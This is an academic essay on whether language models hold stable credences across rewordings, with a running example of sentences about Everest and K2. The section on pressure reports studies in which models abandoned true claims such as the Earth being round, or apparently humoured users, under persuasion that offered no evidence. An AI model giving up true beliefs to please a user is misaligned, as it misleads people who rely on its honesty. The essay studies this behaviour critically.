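Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model instead. The usual ways of inferring people's credences from their choices don't work well for models, because nobody can pay a model for accurate forecasts and it isn't clear that a model has preferences. But researchers can read and edit every activation in a model, which they can't do with a brain. The behavioural evidence is richer now than it was in 2024, since models write and test software over many steps, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out.

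Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Wording-sensitivity affects each condition differently.

*Accuracy* requires that the values researchers read from the representation are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Small differences in value between wordings barely affect accuracy. If S1 ("Everest is higher than K2") gets an invented value of 0.97 and S3 ("Chomolungma is higher than K2") gets 0.88, the squared errors are only 0.0009 and 0.0144, and both sentences still count as true. Accuracy falls when a rewording turns a yes into a no, as negation did for the classifiers that Levinstein and Herrmann tested in 2023.

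Wording-sensitivity most directly violates the *coherence* condition. Under this condition, the values should roughly obey the probability axioms, exist for logical combinations of sentences as well as for simple ones, and stay the same when a rephrasing preserves meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which are related in the same way as S1 and S2 ("K2 is lower than Everest"). They argue that if the values for such a pair were very different, we wouldn't know what the model really believed. The condition clearly applies to S1 and S2, but it's unclear whether it applies to S3, because we first have to decide whether a change of name preserves meaning.

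*Uniformity* requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects. Suppose the truth direction for sentences with "higher than" were the opposite of the one for sentences with "lower than". Each direction might be accurate, but a researcher would have to know the wording before she could read the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition because its purpose is to make the representation useful to us. If researchers learned to predict how the direction changes with wording, they could build that into their method, and the representation would then count as uniform.

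*Use* requires that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by editing activations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, then asking which of two record players, at $50 and $75, someone should buy to save money. If the model now recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper", it was probably using the representation. The same technique could test whether a belief is tied to a name. A researcher could edit the activation for S1, then ask for climbing advice using "Everest" in one question and "Chomolungma" in another. If only the answers about "Everest" changed, the representation would guide behaviour under one name and not the other.

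### Sixteen answers about one patient

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test the interpretationist idea without taking a position on whether it is the right account of belief. They ask whether one number can predict how a model will answer many questions about the same uncertain fact.

The facts come from three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the medical cases, the model reads a description of a person from a US health survey and has to judge whether he or she has chronic kidney disease. In the second set, it reads the record of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The third set contains social science experiments, and the model predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers:

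| Type of answer | How many | What the model has to do in the medical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Report of probability | 3 | Give a number from 0 to 1, pick a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or pick one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |
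| Decision with costs | 4 | Screen or not, when missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy person |

The last three types match. If the probability of disease is p, a bet that gains r points when the disease is present and loses 1 when it is absent is worth pr − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, that is 20%. A model that has a stable belief, follows its instructions and chooses only by average result should therefore answer the 20% threshold, the 4-point bet and the fourfold cost the same way.

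Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has an unobserved number z between 0 and 1, the model's latent degree of belief, and that each answer depends on z and on chance:

z ~ P

aⱼ given z ~ Fⱼ(z), independently for each answer j

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". P describes how the beliefs are spread over all the cases, and Fⱼ turns a belief into an answer to question j. "Independently" means that, once z is known, one answer contains no further information about another, so z has to account for everything the 16 answers have in common. For yes-or-no decisions, they assume that

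ln(Pr(yes) / Pr(no)) = αⱼ + βⱼ × ln(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ above 0

Here αⱼ sets how readily the model says yes to question j, and βⱼ sets how sharply its answer depends on its belief. If α is 4.4 and β is 2, the model is as likely to say yes as no when z is about 0.10. It says yes about 18% of the time when z is 0.05 and about 84% of the time when z is 0.20. The numerical report follows a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve for values between 0 and 1, with its average at z:

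reported number ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

A larger φ means less scatter. If z is 0.20 and φ is 20, reports average 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

These restrictions matter because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any behaviour if the functions Fⱼ were flexible enough, just as a defender can make any probabilities coherent by adding possibilities. Requiring β to be above 0 rules out a model that becomes less willing to screen as its belief in disease rises.

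They estimated α, β, φ and P from about 80% of the cases, using a fifth of those to decide when to stop fitting. On the remaining 20%, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured the accuracy of the predictions by the concordance index, a version of the area under the ROC curve that also works for answers with more than two values, and by R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for.

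For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Scores broadly rose with the models' general ability, and weaker models scored much lower. Google's Gemma 3 4B, the weakest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder illustrate, became more likely to say yes as z rose, but the relationship was loose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came close to having a cut-off in z, saying no below it and yes above it.

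A harder test is whether the inferred belief predicts answers to a kind of question that the researchers left out of the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate α and β of each question with shared ones and put the instructed threshold τⱼ into the equation:

ln(Pr(yes) / Pr(no)) = α + β × [ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(τⱼ / (1 − τⱼ))]

They then fitted the equation to two of the three matched question types and predicted the third, fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, or did both at once. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate, with areas under the curve close to 1 and R² of about 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models became much worse, so an observer would need examples from each new setting to predict those models well.

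Weaker models also often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to recommend the equivalent screening, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder consider a model that puts an event at 60% but refuses a bet at 2:1, which would be worth taking at anything above 33%. Despite this apparent incoherence, the model may have one belief and be poor at turning it into decisions about bets, if its answers to bets rise steadily with the same z that predicts its other answers. Risk aversion would also explain the refusal.

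For the best models, asking for a probability just once gave over 90% of the improvement in prediction over guessing that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Stated confidence did much worse in some earlier tests, but those tests measured whether it tracked the truth of an answer, while this one measures whether it tracks the model's other behaviour.

### Does one number per case count against beliefs in sentences?

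For strong models, three of the 16 answers about a patient predict the other thirteen. This is good evidence against the extreme view that a model's credences attach to whole prompts, since nothing would then connect the answers. It is also evidence against the idea that credences attach to the strings in a prompt. Smolin and Wilder's prompt about whether to vote out a player called Jamie never includes the sentence "Jamie is a Werewolf", yet an inferred degree of belief in that claim helps predict the vote.

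Smolin and Wilder also refitted their equations for all nine models in all three domains with two latent numbers per case instead of one, as a theory of several credences would require. The predictions were almost unchanged. More flexible curves for turning z into answers made no difference.

But the experiment does not test the narrower form of sentence-bound credence, because the prompts hardly vary the wording of the claim. They all call the disease "chronic kidney disease (CKD)" and repeat the same description of the patient. A model could have different credences in the sentences "This patient has chronic kidney disease" and "This patient's kidneys have been failing for a long time" and still give the same 16 answers. In terms of the function E(s, f, c) for elicited probabilities, Smolin and Wilder varied the frame f widely but kept the sentence s almost fixed.

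Even if they varied the wording, their equations would hide some of its effects. Suppose that half of the questions used an unfamiliar name for the disease, and that this name lowered every answer by a similar amount. Each question has its own α, so the fitting would treat the drop as a feature of the question. Concordance wouldn't fall either, because lowering every answer by the same amount doesn't change the patients' order. A single z would fit badly only if the name's effect varied from patient to patient.

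A version that tests wording would be easy to design. For social science experiments, a researcher could ask in half of the questions whether the average was higher under Condition A than under Condition B, and in the other half whether it was lower under B than under A. She would fit the equations once with a single z per case and once with a separate z for each wording, keeping α and β the same across wordings. If separate values predicted held-out answers better, the model would have something like two credences where a coarse-grained theory allows one. If they didn't, the case for a single belief would be much stronger.

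The good fit has another explanation. Sixteen doctors who had never met would rank 500 patients in much the same order, because they would all pay attention to age, diabetes and blood pressure. A single number per patient would fit their answers fairly well, even though no single mind held those numbers. Similarly, a model might judge the patient afresh after each prompt, and its answers might agree because the prompts share a description of the patient rather than because the model has one underlying belief. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

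### Whose belief is it?

The comparison with 16 doctors raises the question of what is supposed to have the belief. One candidate is the model itself, meaning its weights, which are the same in every conversation. Another is a single conversation, which has its own text and ends when the user closes it. A third is a persona, a character the model takes on, such as a helpful assistant.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to language models, a term meant to leave open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a similar view on the grounds that attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, which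 links the stages of a conversation somewhat as memory links a person's earlier and later thoughts. They also introduce two alternatives, which tie the mind either to a persona within a conversation or to a persona of the model.

Whether a difference between S1 and S3 is a fault depends partly on what holds the belief. If the weights do, probabilities from separate conversations are repeated measurements of one believer, and a lasting gap needs explaining. If each conversation has its own beliefs, two conversations that give 0.97 and 0.88 may be no more inconsistent than two people who disagree, and only giving both numbers in the same conversation would be inconsistent. If a persona holds the belief, a change of style might matter more than a change of words, since a question in Yoda's style could bring out a more playful character than the same question in plain English.

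Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much belief conversations share. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case without giving a number. From each piece of reasoning, they started several separate continuations and asked each for a probability. With 30 cases per domain, five pieces of reasoning per case and five continuations from each, this produced 750 answers per model and domain. They then computed the share of the variation within a case that lies between pieces of reasoning:

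share = variance between pieces of reasoning / total variance within the case

When a model gives different probabilities for the same case, typically about half of the variation depends on which line of reasoning it happened to follow, and the rest appears even when the reasoning is identical.

In a second version, they took 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 answers after each. They tried to predict some answers from others that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions from different reasoning were usually better than guessing, but those from the same reasoning were generally better, sometimes by a lot. The comparison with 16 doctors doesn't fit this result, because if a common description of the patient were all that connected the answers, it wouldn't matter which piece of reasoning they followed.

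For these models, then, the weights supply a belief that separate conversations roughly share, and each conversation develops it further. This makes it hard to give a single answer to whose belief it is, but people also form new opinions from old ones. These cases were uncertain and invited reasoning. Conversations about settled facts, such as the heights of famous mountains, would probably differ much less.

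Long conversations can move a model further from its initial positions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. After reading long texts from the opposing side, Grok 4 had changed 27.2% of its positions on political issues. Newer models have since replaced both. The figures don't carry over to settled facts, since the researchers chose questions on which models or people disagree.

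The models' behaviour changed as well as their stated positions. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. GPT-5's implied position changed in 40.6% of cases after the debates and Grok 4's in 23.3% after the reading. But the two measures often differed. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases after debates and its behaviour in 40.0%. To explain both, a single latent belief would need a different scale for each, as Smolin and Wilder found for weaker models and bets.

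### Rewording, evidence and pressure

A change of mind during a conversation isn't the same kind of instability as a different answer to a paraphrase. Whether a credence should move depends on what has changed:

| What changes | What a coherent believer's credence does |
|---|---|
| The wording, with the content unchanged | Stays the same |
| The question or answer format | Stays the same |
| The evidence | Moves if the evidence bears on the claim |
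| The pressure to agree, without new evidence | Stays the same |

Suppose a believer has a credence of 0.97 in S1 and reads about a new survey whose result was ten times as likely if S1 is false as if it is true. The odds on S1 fall from about 32:1 to about 3.2:1, so her credence should fall to about 0.76. If she knows that Chomolungma is Everest, her credence in S3 should also fall to 0.76. She would be equally mistaken to keep both at 0.97 or to lower only one.

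In practice, evidence and pressure are hard to separate. A book that Grok 4 reads about a political issue may contain good arguments, and another person's disagreement can itself be a reason for doubt. So the size of the shifts that Geng and colleagues found doesn't by itself make them errors. They would look more like errors if a model moved equally far whichever side its opponent took.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how stable a model's belief is given its other opinions. They adapt a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb that a belief is stable if it remains probable enough given anything the believer doesn't reject. A model may give similar probabilities to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

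They trained classifiers to sort statements into true, false and neither, using the activations of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A model believes the statements that its classifier marks as true, and it doesn't reject those marked as true or neither. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements. To estimate the probability of P given x, they ran another classifier on the sentence "Given x, P". The graded stability of P is then

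γ(P) = (number of statements x, other than P, that the model doesn't reject and for which Pr(P given x) is above t) / (number of statements x, other than P, that it doesn't reject)

If there are 200 other statements that the model doesn't reject, and P stays above the threshold given 176 of them, γ is 0.88. The typical average γ was 0.88 for statements about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probability of a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in γ.

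To test whether γ is linked to behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 95% interval lay entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. This is at best suggestive evidence that γ is linked to behaviour.

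Graded stability probably also measures sensitivity to wording. Most of the statements about cities are irrelevant to each other, so learning that Surat is in India should not change a coherent believer's probability that Oslo is in Norway. When adding such a statement moves the classifier's number below the threshold, the model's representation is reacting to irrelevant text, much as GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts reacted to a remark about coffee. A measure that counted relevant and irrelevant statements separately would show how much of the instability comes from each.

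*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) studies how models respond to pressure without evidence. It defines core beliefs as those that many others depend on, so that giving them up would force wide changes. The study used five candidates: that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation, a user tried 20 tactics, including appeals to friendship and arguments that a model can't really know anything, but offered no evidence about the claim itself.

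Every model Sokol and colleagues tested eventually endorsed the false alternative or suspended judgement. Eight models available in October 2025 typically gave in within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to the sceptical arguments. For instance, they would concede that their confidence was only a product of training data and withdraw the claim for that reason. The researchers think a believer with core beliefs would keep the belief and question the argument, even without a good reply to it.

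The scoring may make models look less steady than they are. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in at a given turn if it did so in any of the five. A model that gives in at that turn 5% of the time would be counted as giving in about 23% of the time. They also didn't test people or less central beliefs, so we can't tell whether models protect these five claims more than others, or less than people would. A model that types "The Earth is flat" after a plea for trust may also be humouring the user.

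Rewording could help distinguish humouring a user from a change of belief. After GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, agreed that the Earth was flat, it described horizons as edges and the sun as a lamp circling overhead. The change had spread beyond the disputed sentence, but a good storyteller would continue the same way. A researcher could copy the conversation at that point and, in separate continuations, ask the model to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney or explain time zones, without mentioning the Earth's shape. If the answers were still based on a round Earth, the model's belief would have survived the concession. If they were all based on a flat one, the belief would have changed, but it would still be a single belief expressed in many wordings.

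## Which notion of content gives stable beliefs

Suppose a model agrees that the Earth is flat but still plans flights around a globe. To say that it still believes the Earth is round, and that it expresses this belief in many wordings, we need a rule for when two wordings have the same content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that understanding a model requires finding its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and desires, as well as the concepts it represents. Researchers can't say that one of those beliefs is stable without deciding what its content is.

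This section compares five rules for deciding which of the six mountain sentences a model may give different credences without making a mistake. The rules differ on this, so they also differ on how many of the model's probabilities measure the same belief.

### Sets of possible situations

On the coarse-grained view, contents are sets of possible situations, so all six mountain sentences have the same content: S1 ("Everest is higher than K2"), its paraphrase S2, S3 (with the name "Chomolungma"), the double negation S4, the French translation S5, and S6 (with the added arithmetic). All six must therefore have the same credence. The invented probabilities from 0.85 to 0.97 all measure one belief, and researchers can average them.

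The main objection to the coarse-grained view is that people can discover that two names belong to one thing. Chalmers uses the case of Wanda Tinasky, the name signed on letters to two Californian newspapers in the 1980s. In 1998 Don Foster, an English professor, compared the letters with the work of two suspects, the novelist Thomas Pynchon and an obscure poet called Tom Hawkins. Chalmers supposes that Foster began with a credence of 0.5 that each was the author, then found evidence that had a probability of 0.99 if Hawkins was the author and 0.01 if he wasn't. Foster's credence that Tinasky is Hawkins should rise to 0.99. But if Tinasky is Hawkins, then on the coarse-grained view "Tinasky is Hawkins" has the same content as "Hawkins is Hawkins", and Foster was certain of that from the start. On this view, telling a model that Chomolungma is Everest would only tell it that Everest is Everest,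 which makes it hard to explain why the gap between S1 and S3 should close.

Defenders can reply that the theory describes ideal thinkers, who know all true identities. Chalmers answers that such thinkers would have to know everything. Let "Fred" name the truth value of "It will rain in Ghent tomorrow", whatever that value is. If it will rain, Fred is the value *true*, and this identity is necessary because a thing could not have been something else. Anyone who knew all true identities would therefore know whether it will rain in Ghent tomorrow. The same argument works for any other claim, so ideal thinkers would have no uncertainty for credences to represent.

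A better defence is that the uncertainty is about words. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying that he doesn't know whether it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is confident that it's warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so he is unsure how the Fahrenheit scale works. A low number for S3 could likewise express doubt about a name. If a model is 91% sure that "Chomolungma" names Everest, and would reject S3 if it named any other mountain, it should call the sentence true with a probability of 0.91 × 0.97, or 0.88, while its credence about the mountain stays at 0.97. This explanation works well for S3 and S5, but not for S2 or S4 if the model knows what "lower" and "not" mean. Schwarz thinks the hard cases are like S2 and S4, because the thinker has all the information and fails to put it together.

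### Sentences

If credences attach to sentences, the six sentences are six separate objects of credence. Under the standard axioms, only the credence in S4 must equal the credence in S1. The others may differ to the extent that the model doubts their link to S1. The earlier objection that one sentence gets different values in different frames still applies.

Treating sentences as the objects of credence also causes trouble when a thinker has to act. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine someone who could press a piano key with the ring finger of her left hand. "Use second finger from left" and "use fourth finger from right" describe the same option. If equivalent sentences may have different credences, the two descriptions may have different expected values, and the theorist has to decide which one counts. Learning raises the same problem, since someone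 who steps out on a sunny and windy day could end up with different credences depending on whether she updates on "sunny and windy" or "windy and sunny". Elga and Rayo don't think these questions are unanswerable, but a theory that lets equivalent sentences differ in credence has to answer them. For a chatbot advising a climber who wants the higher mountain, such a theory would have to settle whether the advice should follow the 0.97 for S1 or the 0.90 for S4.

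### Ways of thinking of a thing

Mahtani calls claims about credence *opaque*, meaning that their truth can depend on which name or description they use. For instance, Tom may have high credence in a claim about "George Orwell" but not in the same claim with the name "Eric Blair". On this approach, the content of a belief includes a way of thinking of its subject. Several sentences can express the same way of thinking, so belief contents are less fine-grained than sentences.

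Chalmers makes the idea precise with *epistemic scenarios*, which are complete ways that things might turn out, as far as reasoning alone can tell. The content of a sentence for a thinker comes from three steps:

1. Describe a scenario in full without using ordinary names such as "Everest", and specify the thinker's own place in it.
2. Ask how confident she should be in the sentence, supposing that the description is accurate.
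3. Repeat this for every scenario. The content is the set of scenarios for which the answer is 1.

In one scenario, the texts that use "Everest" and the texts that use "Chomolungma" both trace back to the highest peak on Earth. In another, the texts that use "Chomolungma" trace back to a lower peak nearby. S1 is true in both scenarios but S3 is true only in the first, so a model that hasn't ruled out the second may give S3 a lower credence. S2 and S4 are true in exactly the scenarios where S1 is. So is S6, because 7 × 8 can be worked out by reasoning alone. S5 is also true in the same scenarios as S1 for a thinker who has connected the French words with the English ones, but it may not be for someone like Pierre.

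The description has to include the thinker's place because a person could know every fact about the world and still not know who she is. Chalmers adapts a case from the philosopher David Lewis in which Zaphod Beeblebrox, president of the galaxy, watches the whole universe on a screen. He sees himself and an exact twin in an identical galaxy, and can't tell which of the two he is. To describe a language model's place, we would first have to decide whether the thinker is the model, the conversation or the persona.

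No person could take in a complete description of a scenario, and researchers can't write one for a model. But they could write a few pages in which the name "Chomolungma" has a different history, then ask the model how probable S1 and S3 are, supposing the pages are accurate. If only S3's probability falls, the two sentences differ in content for the model. This difference would justify different credences only if the model also gave the story some chance of being true.

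In *Chalmers on the Objects of Credence*, Jesse Fitts (2014) objects that credences don't show what beliefs are about. He defends a version of *referentialism*, on which the content of a belief about a mountain depends only on the mountain and the property that the belief attributes to it. He explains differences in attitude by *guises*, the ways in which a thinker grasps a content. For example, Lois Lane has two guises for the claim that a certain man flies, one as a superhero and one as a reporter, and she believes the claim only under the first. Chalmers answers that credences would then attach to pairs of a guise and a content. Since the objects of credence are whatever credences attach to, they would still be fine-grained.

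Fitts (2021), in *Can Bayesianism Solve Frege's Puzzle?*, replies that a credence function is a mathematical representation of a person, and that we can't infer what beliefs are made of from the objects in that representation. He also argues that each of Chalmers's sets of scenarios plausibly has a corresponding pair of a guise and a content. If so, no pattern of credences could decide between the two views.

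Fitts seems right about this, but the dispute matters little for language models. Whether S1 and S3 express two contents or one content under two guises, a model that doesn't know the name can be excused for giving them different probabilities. It is harder to say when a model has two guises. If every difference in probability were evidence of a new guise, we would have to excuse the difference between S1 and S2 too, and no model could ever be incoherent. So we need evidence of guises other than the differences in probability.

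### Sentences the model treats as interchangeable

Evidence that two sentences have the same content for a model could come from how the model uses them. On this proposal, they have the same content if the model draws the same conclusions from both and acts on both in the same way. Equal probabilities aren't enough, because a model may be 97% sure of S1 and also 97% sure that Paris is in France.

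A researcher could look for these groups by substitution. She writes prompts that use S1 as a premise, for instance by asking which mountain a climber should choose if he wants the higher one, and runs each prompt many times. She then replaces S1 with S2, S3 and so on, and compares how often the model reaches each conclusion. She also runs a second batch with S1, because the difference between the two S1 batches shows how much variation to expect from chance.

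If the model recommends Everest about 90% of the time and she collects 100 answers per sentence, two equivalent sentences will typically differ by about four percentage points by chance. To detect a real difference between 90% and 88% with 80% probability, she would need nearly 4,000 answers per sentence. Six sentences make 15 pairs, so 20 prompts require 300 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 15 of them would look like real differences even if none were.

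Collecting more answers eventually causes the opposite problem. Almost any change of wording probably has some small effect, so with enough data each sentence would end up in its own group. The researcher therefore has to ignore differences below some tolerance, but being within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose the frequencies equal the invented probabilities and the tolerance is 0.03. The frequencies are 0.97 for S1, 0.95 for S5, 0.93 for S2, 0.90 for S4, 0.88 for S3 and 0.85 for S6. Each sentence is within the tolerance of the next, but S1 and S6 are 0.12 apart. If she merges neighbours, all six sentences form one group. If she requires every pair in a group to be within the tolerance, S5 could go with S1 or S2 but not both, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

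She also has to choose the prompts. S1 and S2 aren't interchangeable in a prompt that asks for the first word of the sentence. She would leave this prompt out because it is about words and not mountains, but to do so she already needs some idea of what S1 is about. Mistakes are another problem. A model that confused K2 with Kangchenjunga, a Himalayan peak of almost the same height, would treat sentences about them as interchangeable. If the model's habits determined content, those sentences would have the same content, and the model wouldn't be confused.

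So the groups summarise behaviour and leave out what the sentences are about. Interpretationists might not mind, but they would want the summary to predict something new. The researcher could form the groups from half of her prompts and check whether they predict which sentences are interchangeable in the other half. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. This is some reason for optimism, although Smolin and Wilder hardly varied the wording of the claims.

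### Coarse content with limited access

Elga and Rayo argue that no single credence function can describe someone with ordinary logical ability, who recognizes obvious entailments but misses some difficult ones. Suppose a person's credences must respect only obvious entailments, so that whenever A obviously entails B, her credence in B is at least as high as her credence in A. Proofs often reach surprising conclusions through a chain of obvious entailments. Since her credence can't fall at any step, her credence in the last line must be at least as high as her credence in the first. She therefore respects the entailment from the first line to the last, however hard it is to see.

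Their solution keeps sets of possible worlds as contents but gives up the single function. Following Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, they suggest that a person can have information and be able to use it for some purposes but not for others. In their example, two people are looking for a six-letter English word ending in MT. Both can spell "dreamt" and would use it correctly in an essay, but only one of them solves the puzzle.

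Elga and Rayo describe the stuck solver with an *access table*, which lists conditions and gives a coherent probability function for each. Their *fragmented choice rule* is that in a given condition, a person should choose whatever has the highest expected value according to the function for that condition. An access table for a model might include these rows, with invented numbers:

| Condition | Probability that the mountain is higher than K2 |
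|---|---|
| The prompt calls it "Everest" | 0.97 |
| The prompt calls it only "Chomolungma" | 0.88 |
| The prompt explains that the names belong to one mountain | 0.97 |

The model's beliefs depend on the whole table, because no single row settles them. If a high probability in some row were enough for belief, the stuck solver would believe both that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling and that it isn't. If belief required a high probability in every row, she wouldn't believe that it is, although she plainly does. Elga and Rayo therefore attribute whatever beliefs would lead a rational person to behave roughly as the whole table predicts. On this account, the model is confident that the mountain is higher than K2 but has trouble using that information under one of the mountain's names.

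Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that if a model's beliefs are fragmented, finding them takes careful observation across many contexts, for which classifiers trained on activations seem ill-suited. These classifiers would also have trouble telling a belief from an *acceptance*, a claim that someone is willing to act on for now. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake.

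Elga and Rayo also explain how thinking helps. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson doesn't see this until he considers its parts one at a time. Each step makes some obvious facts about "and", "or" and "not" available to him in every row of his table. His probability for the sentence ends up at 0, and he refuses the bet. He has to respect the obvious links between sentences he is attending to, but not links he hasn't noticed. In the same way, a model could give S4 a lower number than S1 without being at fault, until its own reasoning or the prompt has spelled out what the two negations do.

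A prompt resembles a condition of access. The model's weights hold whatever it learned in training and are the same in every conversation, but the prompt determines how much of that learning affects the answer. The text a model writes while reasoning resembles Watson's train of thought, since each sentence becomes part of the input for the next. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts also fit the comparison, since they became almost perfectly coherent when the events appeared together.

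The comparison fails in other ways. Elga and Rayo assume for simplicity that thinkers have perfect memories, so Watson keeps whatever he works out. Unless the software saves notes, a chatbot begins the next conversation with the same weights and none of its earlier reasoning. A prompt can also supply new information, not just help the model use what it already has. If a prompt states that Chomolungma is Everest, we can't tell whether it taught or reminded the model unless we had already asked for Everest's other names. Some prompts change the answer without doing either, as when a remark about coffee changed GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. We could add rows for coffee, each order of the answer options and each phrasing, but the table would then merely list what the model does. Elga and Rayo, who mention this "laundry-list" worry, want conditions fine enough to capture most of a person's dispositions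 and coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. That is a sensible aim, but it isn't a rule for when to stop adding rows.

Schwarz's objection is more basic. He finds fragmentation more promising than credences in impossible situations, but still calls it "a crude simplification". When he makes a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves, he already knows that the opponent's bishop can reach the relevant square and what each reply allows. People can typically combine two or three such facts but not seven or eight. He thinks the difficulty is retrieving information in the format a task requires from a store that holds it in many formats. The conversion may be too hard, or the store may be poorly indexed. Elga and Rayo's Watson never loses a step, so their theory can explain his failure to add an eighth fact only by supposing that further thought isn't worth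 the trouble.

This fits language models at least as well as people. To judge S5, a model may have to convert information it learned mostly from English text, and to judge S3, it may have to find that information under a less common name. Researchers could test Schwarz's idea by collecting facts that a model gets right one at a time, then asking questions that require two to eight of them. If each fact had an independent 95% chance of being usable, the model would correctly answer 86% of three-fact questions and 66% of eight-fact ones. A steady decline would be hard to explain with a theory that divides information into a few fragments. Schwarz also warns that such failures may have no simple explanation at the level of beliefs. If so, explaining why the six probabilities differ might require a detailed account of the network.

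### Verdicts on the mountain sentences

The table shows when a model may give each sentence a different credence from S1 without being at fault.

| Notion of content | S2 (paraphrase) | S3 (other name) | S4 (double negation) | S5 (French) | S6 (added arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of possible situations | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Sentences, with the standard axioms | If unsure of the link | If unsure of the link | Never | If unsure of the link | If unsure of the link |
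| Ways of thinking | Never | If unsure that the names belong to one mountain | Never | If it hasn't connected the two languages | Never |
| Interchangeable sentences | If it uses them differently | If it uses them differently | If it uses them differently | If it uses them differently | If it uses them differently |
| Coarse content with limited access | Until the link is in view | Until the link is in view | Until the link is in view | Until the link is in view | Until the link is in view |

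The row for ways of thinking treats a name differently from a double negation or a sum because, according to Chalmers, better reasoning would cure ignorance of logic and arithmetic but not ignorance of names. Even with extraordinary powers of reasoning, Foster would have needed to read the letters to learn who wrote them. Someone who doubts S4, or the arithmetic in S6, could settle the matter by reasoning alone.

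Suppose, though, that a model is certain that S1 and S3 have the same truth value, has both sentences and that fact in its prompt, and still gives them probabilities of 0.97 and 0.88. This is a fault in every row except the one for interchangeable sentences, where it is a fault only if the model otherwise uses the two sentences alike. Much of the disagreement between the rows therefore concerns models that don't know the sentences have the same truth value, or that know it but haven't used it.

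### Different purposes, different contents

A company that uses a model to price forecasts needs probabilities for events, however the events are described. An insurer that covers fatal avalanches on Everest has to pay for one on Chomolungma, whether or not the model knows that the names refer to the same mountain. Mahtani argues that claims about objective chance, unlike claims about credence, are not opaque, and Chalmers similarly notes that the chance that a radium atom will decay doesn't depend on how anyone thinks of the atom. If the company quoted 0.88 for S3 and 0.97 for S1, a customer could make a Dutch book against it, even if the difference was reasonable given what the model knew.

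Explaining the model's behaviour requires a finer-grained notion of content. Suppose the model reads several reports of avalanches on Chomolungma and doesn't change its forecast for Everest. On the coarse-grained view, the reports and the forecast are about the same mountain, so we can say the model went wrong but not how. If content includes ways of thinking, we can say the model learned something about the mountain under only one of its names. We can also predict that it will change its forecast if someone mentions that both names refer to the same mountain.

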